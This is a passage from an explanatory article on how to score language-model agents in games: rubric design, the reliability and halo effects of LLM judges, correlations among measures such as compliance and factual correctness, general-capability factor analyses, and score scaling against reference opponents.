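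The evaluator also has to choose which unit to score, such as a claim, a turn or a whole game. If a single fault fails the whole unit, larger units make an agent look worse. In Codenames, for example, counting illegal clues per game instead of per turn made agents look worse.

Each measure then needs either yes/no checks or a description of every level on a scale. Both should refer to something the judge can point to in the text or the log. For example, the judge should check that "the conclusion follows from the stated reasons" rather than that "the reasoning is good". Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this strictly in *ARGUS*, where they build simulated customers to test service agents. Their rubric breaks three measures into yes/no checks, and to fail a turn on any check, the judge has to identify the offending words and the source they conflict with.

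Specific wording also makes a judge steadier. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, ran an automated search for prompts that made language-model judges repeat their own scores more reliably. The better prompts often had finer-grained rubrics and more explicit criteria. For the judge that scored the quality of an agent's plan, agreement between repeated runs rose from 0.63 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (A judge can of course be steady and wrong.)

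Scales with several levels probably need examples too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language models mark learners' essays using written descriptions of each level, but no sample essays. Human raters had given 36.3% of their marks at level 4 or 5, while no language model gave more than 4.2% of its marks at those levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the descriptions. That can't fully explain the gap, because a different kind of judge came close to the raters' accuracy with the same text.

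Some checks won't apply to every turn, since an agent that never mentions the fish stock can't misstate it. Zheng and colleagues count such checks as passes and require the judge to record why they don't apply. This suits one of their uses for the rubric, discarding any turn that contains a fault, but it would make an average misleading. If only two of ten checks apply and the agent fails both, it still scores 80%. For a capability profile, it seems better to leave out the checks that don't apply and report how many remain.

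Before relying on the rubric, the evaluator should have several people score the same turns. The evaluator should then rewrite the checks they disagree on and repeat the test on new turns. Zheng and colleagues had five people score 15 dialogues with a second rubric, which has 12 yes/no checks for a whole conversation. They agreed completely on whether the simulated customer had mixed up two orders. Their agreement was only 0.46 out of 1 on whether the customer had followed its if-then instructions, such as accepting a keyboard without a backlight if nothing else matched. A check like that might work better if split into one check for whether the condition arose and another for whether the customer acted on it.

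### A rubric for the fishery turn

Here is a short rubric for the fishery, with marks for the turn that had all four faults. In that turn, the agent said the stock was 80 tonnes when it was 60, proposed a bigger catch to help the stock recover, announced and landed 12 tonnes against a limit of 10, and forecast that the fleet would land 10 tonnes when it landed 18.

| Measure | Check | Evidence | If there is nothing to check | Mark |
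|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Did the agent give its catch as a number? | The reply | Fail | Pass |
| | Was the catch within the limit? | Rulebook and log | Always applies | Fail |
| Logical consistency | Does the conclusion follow from the stated reasons? | The rationale | Leave out | Fail |
| | Did the agent land what it said it would? | Rationale and log | Leave out | Pass |
| Factual correctness | Is the stated stock right? | The log | Leave out | Fail |
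| | Is the stated limit right? | Rulebook | Leave out | Left out |
| Consequence prediction | Was the forecast of the other fleet's catch within 2 tonnes? | The log, once the season closes | Leave out and report as missing | Fail |

The turn scores 1/2 on compliance, 1/2 on logical consistency, 0/1 on factual correctness and 0/1 on consequence prediction.

The 1/2 for compliance is generous, because the agent earned it by writing a number. Two more easy checks, such as whether it replied on time and named its own fleet, would raise its score to 3/4 even though its catch would still be illegal. An evaluator should therefore publish the result of each check as well as the average. The forecasting mark also depends on an arbitrary tolerance, and the agent would have passed if that tolerance had been 8 tonnes.

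### Programs, people and language models

| Measure | What a program can check | What needs a person or a language model | Can the game record settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Format, legal moves, budgets | Vague instructions, outside law | Yes, for the game's own rules |
| Logical consistency | Probabilities that should sum to 1, announced and actual moves | Whether a conclusion follows from its reasons | Only whether words match actions |
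| Factual correctness | Claims in a fixed format | Finding the claims in ordinary prose | Yes, for the state, the history and the rules |
| Consequence prediction | Forecasts in a fixed format | Finding forecasts in ordinary prose | Yes, for the actions the agent took |

Logical consistency depends most on a reader, because the log can't show whether an argument makes sense.

Programs are cheap to run and give the same answer every time, but they can only check what has been written into code, which is often the part that is easy for agents. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models, all now old, use software tools. A program checked whether each tool call was valid, and a language model scored how well the agent planned and how completely it did the task. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, named a real tool 96.1% of the time, and the strongest, GPT-5, did so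 every time. The gap was wider on the language model's score for respecting the dependencies between tools, where Llama got 0.22 and GPT-5 got 0.65.

Surface clues are an unreliable way to extend what a program can score. A program that treated words like "so" and "therefore" as signs of logic would give the fishery agent credit for "the stock must recover, so the catch should rise", even though the conclusion doesn't follow.

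People can assess arguments, vague instructions and points of law, but they are slow and disagree with one another. Language models are much faster, though their verdicts need checking. It is sensible to use a program for all checks that can be settled from the record, and a language model that people have tested on a sample for the rest.

### When one measure absorbs another

Even a careful judge will confuse two measures if their definitions overlap. Jia and colleagues score agents on seven measures, including logical consistency, which covers whether each step rests on earlier context and reasoning, but also whether the agent followed its system instructions, recovered from errors and finished its own to-do list. Under that definition, a fishery agent that reasons without error but ignores an instruction to stop at 10 tonnes would lose marks for logical consistency. It would probably also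 lose marks for inventing a stock figure, since nothing earlier in the record supports it.

This breadth may do no harm if the aim is to find and fix faults. With a separate judge for each measure, Jia and colleagues found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in research agents' logs. The best version of a single all-purpose judge found 154. These figures don't count false alarms. In a capability profile, however, the breadth would make agent R from the first section look illogical, even though it argues well but often breaks the rules.

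*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) combines measures more openly. Language-model agents bargain over capacity on a mobile network, and a rule-based "Trust Score" for each message is meant to filter out both hallucinations and malicious tactics. A network operator may be happy to block both, but a low score doesn't distinguish misreading the network data, which is a factual error, from trying to manipulate the other agents, which is closer to a breach of the rules.

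### One defect, one measure

Zheng and colleagues tell their judge to count each defect under only one measure, a rule they call "One defect, one owner". For example, inventing an order number counts against faithfulness, and exceeding a budget counts against adherence.

Their second rubric, for whole dialogues, illustrates the double counting that this rule is meant to prevent. In one dialogue, the simulated customer was supposed to ask for expensive hotels and use price only to break a tie. When the agent offered two expensive hotels, the customer simply took the cheaper one. The judge deducted marks for this shortcut under both policy adherence and goal completion.

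The rule is harder to apply when one false belief causes several faults than when two measures could cover the same words. Suppose the fishery agent misreads the limit as 12 tonnes. It writes that the limit is 12, lands 12 and forecasts that it won't be fined, but the authorities fine it. One misreading has made the sentence false, the catch illegal and the forecast wrong. If the judge counts everything under factual correctness, the agent will get full marks for compliance despite breaking the limit. If the judge deducts marks under all three measures, the agent will look as flawed as one with three unrelated weaknesses.

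One solution is to apply the rule to the agent's outputs rather than their causes. The sentence, the catch and the forecast are separate outputs, so each loses a mark under its own measure, and the judge notes that all three seem to share a cause. A developer can then see that correcting the misreading may remove all three faults. The note will sometimes be a guess, because agents don't always write down the belief that caused the faults.

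### Why 89% agreement can be poor

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *TactiNavi*, studied a language model that coaches players of a commercial game, for instance on which characters to send into battle. They had a second language-model call judge whether the coach's advice was correct, and compared its verdicts with those of experts. The two agreed on 89.0% of turns. On the 154 turns in the comparison, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

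| | Experts found an error | Experts found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found an error | 10 | 8 |
| Judge found no error | 9 | 127 |

For error detection, precision is the share of the judge's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of real errors that the judge flagged. Here 10 of the judge's 18 flags were correct, so its precision was 55.6%. It missed 9 of the 19 real errors, so its recall was 52.6%.

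Agreement was high anyway because errors were rare. A judge that marked every turn correct would have agreed with the experts on 135 of the 154 turns, or 87.7%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The judge found errors in 11.7% of turns and the experts in 12.3%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would find an error in about 1.4% of turns (0.117 × 0.123), and neither would in about 77.4% (0.883 × 0.877). That makes *p*ₑ about 0.789, and kappa is (0.890 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that never reads anything gets 0. The kappa among the experts was only 0.69, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be the experts' mistakes.

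The same verdicts can score very differently on another statistic. Zheng and colleagues use Gwet's AC1, because kappa can be low when nearly every check is a pass, even if the judges rarely disagree. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets the chance agreement to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of turns marked as errors. For the coaching judge, π is 0.12, the chance agreement is 0.21 and AC1 is 0.86. So the AC1 of 0.81 that they report for their own judge doesn't show that it was better than a judge with a kappa of 0.48. Publishing the four counts would let readers calculate any of these statistics.

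Precision also depends on how often the agent goes wrong, so a judge that works well enough on weak agents can be nearly useless for finding the faults of strong ones. The coaching judge caught 52.6% of errors and wrongly flagged 5.9% of correct turns. If those rates stayed the same for a coach that was wrong half the time, precision would rise to 90%, although agreement would fall to 73%. If they stayed the same for a coach that was wrong on 1% of turns, precision would be about 8%, meaning roughly 11 of every 12 alarms would be false.

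The judge's estimate of the overall error rate was almost right (11.7% against the experts' 12.3%) because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. It could have given the coach a roughly accurate average score without identifying which turns were wrong. But the errors needn't cancel out for another agent. Liu and colleagues found that false alarms were more common on longer replies, so a wordier agent might score worse for the same quality of advice.

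When Liu and colleagues added program checks that failed any advice breaking one of four rules, such as by recommending a character the player didn't have, the verdicts' agreement with the experts fell from 89.0% to 85.7%. Either the checks were too strict or they caught errors the experts had missed.

### The order of the rubric

A language-model judge's scores can depend on the order in which the rubric lists its measures. To reduce this effect, Wang and colleagues had the judge score each task five times, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the results. They tested this method on 50 tasks with three judges. With the method, the standard deviation of the three judges' scores for a task fell from 16.8% of their mean to 15.1%. Human reviewers also agreed more with the scores, rating their agreement at 1.43 out of 2, compared with 1.24 without the method.

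That is a modest improvement, and it may not come from the shuffling. Wang and colleagues compared five shuffled runs with a single unshuffled one, and averaging five runs would reduce random variation even if the order never changed. Comparing the shuffled runs with five runs in a fixed order would have separated the two effects. Shuffling also doesn't stop a judge's assessment of one measure from affecting its score on another.

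### Judges that make the same mistakes

Another common safeguard is to use several judges, so that one might catch what another misses. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by comparing ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. All the judges scored the same 5,003 items from nine human-marked datasets, which included chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies, but no games.

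The decision models did well for their price. One of them, Jev, cost about six cents for the whole job. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much, and in 27 accuracy comparisons with Jev they were clearly better in four and clearly worse in four.

But the two kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes. On all seven sets that used graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human marks. Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 84 wrong answers on those sets about which Jev was most confident, and checked three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. The other ten verdicts cover at most ten items, so all four judges gave the same wrong answer on at least 74 of the 84. Pooling the judges' verdicts was never clearly more accurate than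 using the most accurate single judge.

A verdict counts as wrong here if it differs from the human mark, but the human raters disagreed about most of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear rubric. Even so, agreement among judges from different companies is weak evidence that a score is right. Evaluators who ask people to review only the cases where the judges disagree would miss most of these errors, so they should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

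## Whether the four scores measure four different things

The fishery example showed that an agent can fail any one of the four measures while passing the other three, so the measures differ in meaning. Their scores might still carry the same information. If agents that get their facts right almost always obey the rules, reason consistently and forecast well too, the other three scores add little to the score for factual correctness.

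Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. If each agent *i* scores *x*ᵢ on one measure and *y*ᵢ on another, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages,

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

The result is 1 if the agents lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and about 0 if there is no such trend. For the invented agents P, Q and R, logical consistency and factual correctness correlate at 0.998, and compliance and consequence prediction at −0.88. (With three agents, neither figure would mean much even if the scores were real.)

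Discriminant validity is evidence that two measures capture different things. A low correlation is the usual evidence, but it isn't enough, because random noise doesn't correlate with anything. An evaluator who replaced the consistency score with a dice roll would find it wonderfully distinct from the other three. More generally,

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

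where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise. If two qualities really correlate at 0.9, but the scores have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the observed correlation will be about 0.47. So an evaluator also needs to check reliability, for example by scoring each agent's odd and even games separately and seeing whether the two results agree.

A high correlation is ambiguous too. Some agents may be better at everything, but the scoring method can also make the scores move together, either because one judge gave them all or because the evaluator calculated them from the same replies.

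### One judge for every score

The halo effect is when a judge's general impression of a response affects its scores on separate measures. A judge who reads the fishery agent's backwards argument may think less of the agent and mark down its stock figure, even if the figure is right. To avoid this, Rao and Callison-Burch had their language-model judges score one criterion at a time, citing research on human raters that goes back to 1920.

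In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in 12 language models, having fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which gives separate marks for five skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so the plain correlation between marks would exaggerate the halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to estimate each mark from the essay's quality and the judge's severity, then correlated the differences between the actual and estimated marks. This "residual halo" averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

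Whether that is worse than human raters is unclear. In the planned comparison, trained raters of English essays averaged 0.148, and the models exceeded them by slightly more than the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the models and the people had marked different essays on different scales. When Sunkavalli had the models mark the English essays on the same traits as the people, the result reversed:

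| English essays | Models (median) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures had also changed from the halo of between 0.00 and 0.26 found when the statistical model was fitted to the same people's marks alone. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, which seems right, and warns against comparing halo figures across studies that use different essays or calculations.

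The remedy is on firmer ground. Six of the cheaper models marked the essays again, with a separate call for each skill. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. (This test wasn't part of the original plan.)

Judging several measures together can also distort scores even when no general impression is involved. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on the same response when they saw one rubric item at a time and when they saw all the items at once. The verdicts should have been the same. On medical conversations with up to ten items each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on an item 88.7% of the time, but the full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Randomness doesn't explain this, since the judges' verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same task.

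The 36% is less bad than it sounds, because changing one verdict in ten is enough to prevent a match. Scoring an agent on four measures is more like marking general-purpose answers from 1 to 5 on three skills. On a set of such answers, Qwen3-32B gave the same mark 70% of the time, and all three marks matched for 41% of answers.

Halo makes an agent's scores more similar, but judging criteria together can also make the scores differ more. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 for comprehension and 3 for factuality when it judged them separately, but 4 and 2 when it judged them together. A reader who saw only the second pair would think the answer was weak on factuality, a weakness the same judge hadn't found when it scored factuality alone.

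Judging each rubric item in a separate call makes verdicts steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Of the four judges tested on the medical conversations, two agreed more with GPT-4.1 when they judged the items separately and two when they judged them together. One rubric item may sometimes draw the judge's attention to something relevant to another.

Neither study involved strategic play, since essays and medical answers have no opponents or game log, and nobody knows how much halo arises when a judge reads a negotiation or a war game. An evaluator could measure this with the fishery turns in the first section, most of which contain exactly one fault. If changing the stated stock from 60 tonnes to 80 also lowers the judge's mark for logical consistency, the judge isn't scoring the measures separately. This test is more informative than a correlation because only one thing has changed.

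### Scores calculated from the same replies

Scores can also depend on each other through their formulas, even when a program calculates them. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) provide a good example in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* because they found and corrected a problem with an analysis they had published. Their test, RQEval, scores models on six measures. They applied it to seven models and 975 questions from four datasets: math word problems, multiple-choice exam questions, yes/no questions that need common sense, and questions they wrote themselves. None of the questions involves an opponent. Each correlation uses 28 observations, one per model per dataset.

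| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of final answers that are right | – |
| Consistency | How often three answers to the same question match | 0.928 |
| Efficiency | Correctness combined with brevity | 0.917 |
| Robustness | How often a right answer stays right after the question is reworded | 0.627 |
| Stability | How similar in meaning three rationales for the same question are | 0.573 |
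| Local coherence | How rarely neighboring steps of a rationale contradict each other | −0.083 |

Some of these correlations are built in. For each question, efficiency is

2*c*(1 − *t*) / (*c* + 1 − *t*)

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is the length of the reply on a scale from 0 to 1. A right answer with *t* = 0.25 scores 0.86, and a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is. A model that gets more questions right will therefore tend to look more efficient even if it writes no less.

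One way to check for this is partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among cases with the same value of a third. When Şenol and colleagues hold correctness fixed, the correlation between consistency and efficiency falls from 0.874 to 0.153, and the correlation between robustness and efficiency falls from 0.566 to −0.029. An evaluator can therefore predict much of a model's efficiency from its correctness, and also knowing its consistency adds little to the prediction.

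Local coherence is the obvious exception, and it is also the measure closest to logical consistency. Its formula is

coherence = 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1/(*n*ᵢ − 1)] Σⱼ ψ(*s*ⱼ, *s*ⱼ₊₁)

Here *N* is the number of rationales, *n*ᵢ is the number of steps in rationale *i*, and ψ is the output of a small language model that checks whether step *s*ⱼ and the next one contradict each other. If ψ is 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise, a five-step rationale with a contradiction in one of its four pairs of adjacent steps scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

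The low correlation between coherence and correctness may mean that they are separate abilities, but it could also come from a weak measure of coherence. A one-sentence answer, such as "The stock must recover, so the catch should rise", scores a perfect 1.0 because it has no neighboring steps to compare. The formula would also miss a contradiction between the first step and the fifth, or among three claims when any two of them are compatible. Phi-2, a small old model, had the lowest correctness of the seven models (0.426) and the highest coherence (0.860). On the yes/no questions, it scored 0.524 for correctness, about what guessing would achieve, and 0.974 for coherence. Şenol and colleagues accept that the measure rewards very short replies, and suggest adjusting it for the depth of reasoning.

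The correlation is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.435 to 0.291, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because the 28 observations reuse the same seven models. By contrast, in Andrews and Sarkar's betting test, which measures coherence differently, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, though this may be partly because both scores came from the same forecasts. Whether logical consistency appears separate from accuracy seems to depend heavily on how the evaluator defines and measures consistency.

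The correction to RQEval shows that a flawed measure can appear to measure something distinct. The original version scored consistency by comparing the full text of replies, so two replies with the same answer in different words could count as inconsistent. Correctness and consistency correlated at only 0.160, and the paper described the six measures as largely independent. The corrected version compares only the final answer extracted from each reply, which raised the correlation to 0.928. The number of pairs of measures with a correlation below 0.5 fell from 11 of 15 to 6 of 15.

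It also changed the rankings. Şenol and colleagues combine the six scores using seven sets of weights, meant for uses such as medical triage or legal work. In the original version, DeepSeek-V3 ranked anywhere from second to fifth depending on the weights. In the corrected version, six of the seven sets rank all the models identically. The seventh gives half its weight to efficiency, and it swaps two pairs of models whose totals differ by 0.005 or less. This is what one should expect when most of the scores rise and fall together, because shifting weight from one to another hardly changes the order. (The correction also fixed two sets of weights and some model settings, so the new way of extracting answers may not account for all of the change.)

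The same thing can happen with the four measures in a game. Suppose three agents are equally good, each getting 80% of its facts and 60% of its forecasts right whenever the harness can read its replies. The harness can read all of the first agent's replies, 90% of the second's and 70% of the third's, and the evaluator scores unreadable replies as zero. The agents' factual scores become 80%, 72% and 56%, and their forecasting scores 60%, 54% and 42%. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, although the agents don't differ in knowledge or foresight. GAMEBOT had this kind of problem when it counted DeepSeek-R1's missing answers as wrong. Overlapping rubric definitions also create false correlations.

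### One ability behind every score

If the scores still move together after an evaluator has removed all of these artefacts, the natural explanation is that some agents are more capable than others. Charles Spearman made a similar argument about people in 1904. He noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. The usual statistical tool is principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among test-takers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically captures 40–60% of the variation among people.

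Language models can look even more one-dimensional. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave each of 179 models a single capability number. They predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

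score = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average, and for those with more than 40 scores, 81%. That is impressive for one number per model, though they fitted the formula to the same scores it was predicting.

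Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues point to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of nearly the same data. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second was only borderline significant. Models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and math scored higher on it, and the top five were all Claude models.

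Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large first component. A single deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for the four measures because, if developers have to improve each ability separately, a model's skill at forecasting doesn't guarantee that anyone has worked on its compliance.

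The choice of models also affects how strongly the scores correlate. As Krakauer points out, early models were bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, so any sample that mixes them will show high correlations. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% once models trained to reason at length appeared. The last group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, someone choosing between two current models needs to know how scores correlate among current models, and a correlation that includes GPT-3.5 could mislead them.

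The choice of tests matters too. Most of these benchmarks measure knowledge and problem-solving, and none measures compliance in a game. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses tests somewhat closer to the four measures. Across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, one factor captured 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three factors captured 77% and fitted well. One of the three, how strictly a model refuses requests, was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with another that rested partly on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This is some evidence that what a model will do can vary independently of what it gets right, though refusing a harmful request isn't the same as keeping to a catch limit.

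Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for general and specific abilities at once. They used individual answers from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and compared six theories of how the answers were related. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor, a factor specific to the benchmark, and noise. The general factor was strong and rose steadily with model size. A tenfold increase in size barely changed the factor specific to following instructions (−0.08 units, compared with +1.05 for the general factor), but models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 units higher on it.

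That theory assumes the specific factors are unrelated to the general one, so their independence isn't a finding. The contrast between size and tuning is more informative, because the assumption didn't guarantee it. It suggests that building a bigger model helps an agent that ignores instructions only by making it more capable overall. However, the benchmark labels sorted the questions less neatly than the theory implies. Some of the more flexible theories still fitted well after Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks.

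Ranking the models by the general factor alone gave an order that correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but of those in its top 1%, only one stayed in the top 1%. Two rankings of thousands of models can therefore correlate highly and still disagree almost completely about which models are best.

### Does a general ability make profiles redundant?

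If one ability drives most scores, an evaluator could measure whichever score is easiest to measure and infer the others. HELM Lite dropped robustness and fairness for roughly this reason. This approach may be good enough for quickly ranking a wide range of models, but it causes problems when someone has to decide about a particular agent.

Suppose factual correctness and compliance correlate at 0.9, and compliance scores average 75% with a standard deviation of 15 points. If we predict an agent's compliance from its factual score, the error has a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 6.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of agents with an average factual score will have compliance scores between about 62% and 88%. At a correlation of 0.7, the range is about 54% to 96%. An owner who inferred Agent R's compliance from its factual score would be badly misled.

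Şenol and colleagues make the same point about their own correlated scores. Correctness and efficiency correlate at 0.917, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on correctness (0.674 against 0.719) but higher on efficiency (0.582 against 0.540).

The general-ability argument is a good reason to distrust a surprising score. If agents' scores nearly always agree, a single low one is more likely to be a fluke or a scoring error than it would be if the measures were unrelated. An evaluator who finds that a strong agent scores 0.60 on compliance should run more games and read some of the failures before reporting a weakness. But without measuring compliance, the evaluator would have no surprising score to check.

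Correlations alone probably can't settle how separate the four measures are. It would be more useful to alter something about an agent, such as its tuning, prompt or tools, and see which scores change. In WARBENCH, for example, compressing Qwen3.5-4B hurt its compliance with the law much more than the quality of its military decisions. That result covers one small model and one kind of change, and decision quality isn't among the four measures. A similar experiment in the fishery would give the agent a calculator and test whether its forecasts improve while its compliance stays the same.

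## Common scales and radar charts

Comparing or averaging an agent's scores on different measures requires a common scale. A shared range of 0 to 1 is not enough, because the same number can mean different things on different measures. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on both compliance and consequence prediction. The compliance score means it breaks a rule on one turn in five, which is poor, since a program picking at random from a menu of legal actions would never make an illegal move. The prediction score could be excellent or worthless, depending on what the agent had to predict.

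### Why equal scores needn't be equally good

Suppose the agent has to predict each season whether the other fleet will exceed its catch limit. Tossing a coin would score 0.5. But if the other fleet exceeds its limit in 90% of seasons, always answering "yes" would score 0.9, so an agent that scores 0.8 has done worse than one that ignores the situation. The evaluator can correct for this with the formula for Cohen's kappa, replacing chance agreement with the score of the best strategy that ignores the situation. The agent's 0.8 then becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 if that strategy scores 0.5, and −1 if it scores 0.9.

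The highest achievable score may also be below 1. If the other fleet exceeds its limit at random in 80% of poor seasons and 20% of good ones, even a forecaster who knows those rates can expect to score only 0.8, so the agent's 0.8 would be as good as anyone could expect to do. A maximum score can also hide differences between agents. When the harness only accepts choices from a menu of legal moves, every agent scores 1.0 for legal moves, including agents that would have broken the rules without the menu.

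Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. An agent that correctly answers 90% of easy forecasting questions and 50% of hard ones will score 0.82 on a test where 80% of the questions are easy and 0.58 on a test where 20% are.

Rubric marks are also hard to average, because a scale from 1 to 5 gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Suppose one agent gets 3 on both of its turns, and another gets 2 and 5. The second has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But the step from 2 to 3 might separate broken arguments from sound ones and matter four times as much as each of the other steps. The levels would then be worth 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, and the first agent would have the higher average, 6 against 5. Reporting the share of turns at each level avoids deciding how much each step matters.

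### Choosing the ends of the scale

Min-max scaling is the usual way to put different measures on one scale. It converts a score *x* to

scaled score = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

so that the chosen minimum becomes 0 and the chosen maximum becomes 1. The evaluator can use theoretical limits, which are the lowest and highest scores the measure allows, or observed limits, which are the lowest and highest scores among the agents tested.

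For the invented agents P, Q and R, the theoretical limits are 0 and 1, so scaling by them changes nothing. Observed limits change a great deal:

| Agent | Compliance | Logical consistency | Factual correctness | Consequence prediction | Mean before scaling | Mean after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Q | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
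| R | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

P and Q were tied before scaling, but P is now far ahead. The three agents' factual scores differ by at most 0.14 and their prediction scores by up to 0.44, but scaling stretches both ranges to 1. Q now gets zero for factual correctness and logical consistency because it came last on both, though by fairly small margins. Q was the most even of the three agents, with original scores all between 0.75 and 0.79, but it looks very uneven after scaling.

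Stretching a narrow range also magnifies noise. If luck moved an agent's factual score by 0.03, its scaled score would move by 0.21.

Observed limits also make each agent's score depend on the other agents in the test. If a fourth agent, S, joins and scores 0.05 on prediction, P's scaled prediction score rises from 0 to 0.41, although P hasn't changed. If S also scores 0.80 on compliance and 0.40 on both logical consistency and factual correctness, P's mean becomes 0.80 and R's becomes 0.74. P then overtakes R for first place, even though S is worse than both.

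Observed limits are still useful for measures with no obvious best or worst value, such as profit or a forecast's error in tonnes. They also spread out agents whose scores are bunched together, which helps someone choosing among only those agents. But the results shouldn't go into a table that anyone will later extend.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams built agents around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The agents haggled over fruit, organized strikes and negotiated alliances in Concordia, a text-based simulation. The paper puts the scenarios on a common scale by setting each one's lowest theoretically possible score to 0 and its highest to 1.

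The average agent scored 0.426, which isn't necessarily less than half of what was achievable, because the highest possible score may depend on other players' cooperation or on luck. Averages also varied widely by scenario, with one approaching 0.9, so a score of 0.5 might be impressive in one scenario and poor in another. It was more informative to compare the agents with a fixed baseline called the "rational agent", which only five clearly outperformed.

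### Fixed opponents as reference points

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds its scale from fixed reference programs. It tests language models on eight games against conventional game-playing programs from Botzone, an online platform. Level 0 is a program that makes random legal moves. The programs at each higher level typically beat those one level below in 70–90% of games.

A model moves up a level when it wins at least half of its games against the current one, not counting draws. Its score is the level where it stops, plus its progress there, which is twice its win rate against that level. A model that wins 34% of its games against level 1 therefore scores "level 1, 68%". Tic-tac-toe uses draws instead of wins, because perfect play always ends in a draw. Since models play against levels rather than one another, adding a new model doesn't change earlier scores. This also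 takes fewer games, because 20 models would need 190 pairings to play one another.

The table gives some results for three models, all now old.

| Model | Gomoku (five in a row) | Reversi | Chess | Texas Hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Level 5, 25% | Level 4, 75% | Level 1, 0% | Matched or beat the top level |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Level 3, 63% | Level 2, 47% | Level 1, 0% | Level 2, 72% |
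| GPT-5.2 | Level 3, 88% | Level 1, 73% | Level 2, 0% | Level 1, 97% |

(The paper's caption calls these percentages win rates. But a model that won 88% of its games would have moved up, so they are presumably the doubled figures.)

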